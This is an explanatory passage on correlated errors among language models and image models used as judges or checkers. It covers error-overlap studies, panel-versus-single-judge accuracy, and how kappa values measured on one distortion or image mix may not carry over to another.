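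Later studies found that language models also tend to share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs among 71 models. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models did so more often, even when they came from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two responses was better. On 400 pairs from RewardBench, the three models were right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The correlation for five smaller open models was 0.20.

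### Independence against accuracy in panels of judges

The low correlation does not make the smaller models better checkers. They were right on only 66% of the pairs, so two of them would both be wrong on about 16%, by the formula for equal accuracies. Two of the frontier models would both be wrong on about 5%, even though each repeats about 60% of the other's errors.

Adding more independent judges can lower accuracy. On RewardBench, a majority vote of the three frontier models was right on 93.3% of the pairs, while a mixed panel of 11, which added three Gemini models and the five smaller ones, was right on 91.5%. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the original three were only slightly more accurate than the others, and the mixed panel was right more often (71.3% compared with 68.0%). Diversity is thus more useful when the added judges are nearly as accurate as the original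 ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found something similar with nine models from seven families. Their average error correlation was 0.39 on the main dataset, so their average error varied about as much as that of two independent judges. The best single model was 6.5 points more accurate than the panel on one dataset, 2.5 points more accurate on another, and about equally accurate on the third. Choosing the best model on the same questions used to score it favours it slightly, but probably not by 6.5 points.

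### Using a kappa outside the test that produced it

The formulas for repeated errors apply to both text and images because they use only right and wrong answers, but kappa values measured on one do not apply to the other. Two models' errors were more alike than a person's and a model's in both Steyvers and colleagues' images and Shi and colleagues' questions. However, the finding that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable comes from language models. Experiments with images have mostly compared models' accuracy with how closely their errors match people's. CAPA requires a fixed list of options, whereas many real answers are free text with no single correct version.

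Even among images, a kappa measured on one distortion may not hold for another, as Geirhos and colleagues found with edge drawings and silhouettes in 2020. If a user measures a kappa of 0.1 on noisy images but the value on blurred images is 0.5, a checker with 75% accuracy will repeat 63% of the errors on the blurred images instead of the expected 33%. Accuracy can also change between distortions, which may matter even more.

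The mixture of images matters too, because researchers calculate kappa within each condition, while a checker in practice sees easy and hard images together. In the earlier pooling example, two observers had a kappa of zero on the easy images and on the hard ones. Across all 200 images, each was wrong on 80, and they were wrong together on 50. Each therefore repeated 63% of the other's errors, although a kappa of zero and an accuracy of 60% would suggest 40%. The pooled kappa of 0.375, with the same accuracy, gives the correct 63%. To predict how many errors a checker will catch, a user should therefore pool the test images in the proportions expected in practice.
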